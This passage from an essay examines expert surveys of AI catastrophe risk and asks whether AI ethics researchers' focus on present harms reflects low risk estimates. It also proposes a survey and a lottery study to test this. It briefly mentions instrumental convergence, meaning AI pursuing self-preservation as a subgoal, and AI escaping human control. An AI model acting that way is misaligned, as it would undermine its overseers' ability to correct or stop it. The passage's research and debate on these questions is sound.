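We can't tell from these figures whether researchers have become more or less worried since 2023. The AI Impacts question had no deadline, and it counted permanent disempowerment, which might not kill anyone. The panel's forecasts also depend on the scenario. Someone who accepted the medians and thought the two scenarios equally likely, with nothing in between, would put the risk by 2100 at 6 percent.

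People who agree about how dangerous very capable AI would be can therefore still disagree about the risk, because they expect progress at different speeds. An ethics researcher who expects slow progress could share the panel's median view and put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent. Her choice of work would be unlikely to reveal this, since it sets at most an upper limit on her estimate. If that limit were 10 percent, she could hold any view in the table except the one for 2100 under rapid progress.

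The definition of a catastrophe matters as much as the scenario. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050. That financial threshold is about the same as the one MIT's Delphi study used for a catastrophe. So an expert could truthfully call a catastrophe likely or unlikely, depending on what the interviewer meant by the word.

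Concern may have grown since June. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35 percent said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Differences between the questions may explain part of the gap, and support for slowing down doesn't measure how likely researchers think a catastrophe is.

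### People who have never formed a probability

Many people who focus on present harms may never have formed a considered estimate of how likely catastrophe is, in which case there is no estimate to infer from their focus. Both the inference and the defense assume they have one, whether low or high.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts, most of them academics, how well they knew several ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent systems to pursue certain subgoals, like self-preservation, whatever their main goal is. Sixty-three percent had at most heard of the term. The less familiar people were with the idea, the more they tended to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are "generally overstated". Field suggests that some skepticism comes more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing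 with it.

The correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in people's answers. The sample also included about ten safety researchers, most of whom Field had recruited through the fellowship program that funded his survey. They knew the terms and were worried about the risk, so they may have produced much of the correlation. Even a real correlation wouldn't show that reading about AI safety makes people worried, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about it.

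Other surveys don't clearly show the same pattern. AI Impacts looked separately at respondents who said they had given "a little" or "very little" thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Their median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5 percent, the same as for everyone else.

AI Impacts uses this result to argue that worried people didn't inflate the median by responding more often. The argument is good, but the result also raises doubts about what the median measures. AI Impacts illustrated "very little" thought with the words "I can't remember thinking about this." Someone who chose that answer and then gave a probability of 5 percent probably came up with the number while filling in the form. A reply to *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most machine-learning researchers will give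 a number in a survey that doesn't represent a probability they actually hold.

Several results fit this explanation. AI Impacts asked 661 other respondents, chosen at random, a narrower question about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. Their median estimate was 10 percent, compared with 5 percent for extinction or disempowerment from AI by any route, even though the narrower outcome can't be more likely. Mentioning a cause apparently made the outcome seem more likely. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were almost a million times lower after seeing the odds of other rare events, such as being killed by lightning. AI Impacts replies that researchers have observed an effect this large only once, and that people who have thought a lot about the subject give estimates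 similar to or somewhat higher than those of people who haven't.

A single event can also change people's estimates. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after an hour-long talk and discussion at Harvard. Of the 15 who had already heard a little about the arguments, nine raised their probability of extinction or disempowerment and nobody lowered it. Their average rose by about 12 percentage points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

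These people were not typical, since they had chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their median answer beforehand was already between 40 and 60 percent. Soares, who co-wrote the book, gave the talk, so some people may have felt pressure to agree with him. Field had his participants read short articles, some about the dangers of advanced AI, and found no significant change in their opinions. Still, an estimate that moved 12 points in an hour was probably not a settled belief.

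People without a settled probability can still have firm opinions. Field found that his respondents tended to see AI either as a tool that people control or as an agent that they might not be able to control. Someone who has always thought of AI as a tool may find the idea of AI causing extinction absurd without having a probability for it. Others have mixed views. In Field's survey, 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both.

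### Who chooses AI ethics

Even where people have settled credences, a survey of AI ethics researchers could easily mislead us about what causes their focus. If most of them said catastrophe was very unlikely, that belief might have led them into the field, or they might have picked it up from colleagues after joining. Kestin and Soares mention that career choice may similarly bias the estimates of AI researchers in general downward, since someone who expected AI to end humanity might well decide not to build it.

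Suppose 1,000 students could go into AI ethics or another field. Half put the chance of catastrophe below 1 percent, and half put it above. AI ethics attracts 200 of the 500 students with estimates below 1 percent and 100 of the 500 with estimates above it. Ten years later, all 300 are still in the field because their skills, jobs and colleagues are there.

All 300 can truthfully cite their expertise as a reason for working on present harms. But two-thirds of them entered the field with a low credence, compared with half of all the students, so learning that someone works in AI ethics doubles the odds that she started with one. Division of labor explains why these people stay in the field, but their working there is still some evidence that a low credence led them to enter it.

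Their credences may also have changed since then. Suppose half of the 200 became much more worried as AI improved but didn't change jobs. Two-thirds of the field would now have high credences, so an observer who correctly worked out what most researchers believed as students would be wrong about what most believe today.

Gender could also produce the association, even if beliefs about extinction had no effect on choice of work. In the UCL survey, 8 percent of women named bias as their main worry, compared with 4 percent of men. In the AI Impacts survey, women generally expected less extreme outcomes from AI, whether good or bad. If women are more likely to study bias because more of them have experienced it, and also tend to give lower probabilities of extinction, then low probabilities would be more common among bias researchers than among other AI researchers. To test this, a survey would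 have to compare bias researchers with other AI researchers of the same gender.

### A study that could separate the explanations

No published survey seems to have recorded both how likely AI ethics researchers think a catastrophe is and why they chose their work. A research team could start such a survey by inviting everyone who has published at FAccT or AIES, and staff of regulators and civil-society groups. Like AI Impacts, the team should pay respondents and keep the invitation vague, so that people who dislike talk of extinction don't stay away.

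The questions about careers should come first, so that mentioning catastrophe doesn't influence the answers. Respondents would then estimate the chance of a precisely defined event, such as the panel's catastrophe by 2050, or choose "I have never thought about it." The team could repeat the question a month later. If someone answers 1 percent in March and 20 percent in April, we shouldn't use either number to explain her career.

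The most useful questions would be about what respondents would do in other circumstances. The team could test the division-of-labor defense by asking four groups what share of their time they would spend on catastrophic risk. The first group would imagine being convinced that a catastrophe had a 20 percent chance of happening by 2050, but keeping their present job and funding. The second would keep their own probability estimate and imagine that their employer had widened their remit and would pay for retraining. The third would imagine both changes, and the fourth would report what they do now. The results might look like these invented ones.

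| Share of time on catastrophic risk | Present job and funding | Wider remit and paid retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Own credence | 2% | 5% |
| Credence of 20% | 4% | 45% |

These results would support the defense, because a much higher credence in catastrophe makes almost no difference unless the job changes too. The 5 percent also matters, since it suggests that most respondents don't now think catastrophe likely enough to work on, or haven't thought about it. If the 4 percent were 40, the defense would fail as an explanation, because respondents would be free to move and would do so if they were more worried. If the 45 percent were only 5, neither their jobs nor their credences would be keeping them on present harms. They might believe that safety research achieves nothing, or that they owe more to people whom AI is already harming. To find out whether respondents were relying on others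 to work on catastrophic risk, the team could tell some of them to suppose that hardly anyone was doing so.

People are bad at predicting their own behavior, so a funder could test the same thing with real money. Suppose 400 AI ethics researchers state their credences and apply for a year's paid retraining in any field of AI research, and the funder chooses 100 by lottery. If many of the winners with high credences move to catastrophic risk and similar researchers who lost the lottery don't, then money and training were holding them back. If nearly all the winners with high credences choose another year of work on bias, then something else was holding them back. But the applicants would be unusually willing to retrain, so the result might not hold for colleagues who didn't apply.

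Neither the questionnaire nor the lottery would show why people went into AI ethics. To find out, researchers would have to ask students how likely they think a catastrophe is before they specialize, then follow them for several years. If the students who later choose AI ethics already thought catastrophe less likely than their classmates did, belief probably influences who enters the field, though the researchers would still have to account for differences such as gender. If the two groups start with similar estimates and diverge only after they take jobs, working in the field or spending time with colleagues is probably changing what they believe.
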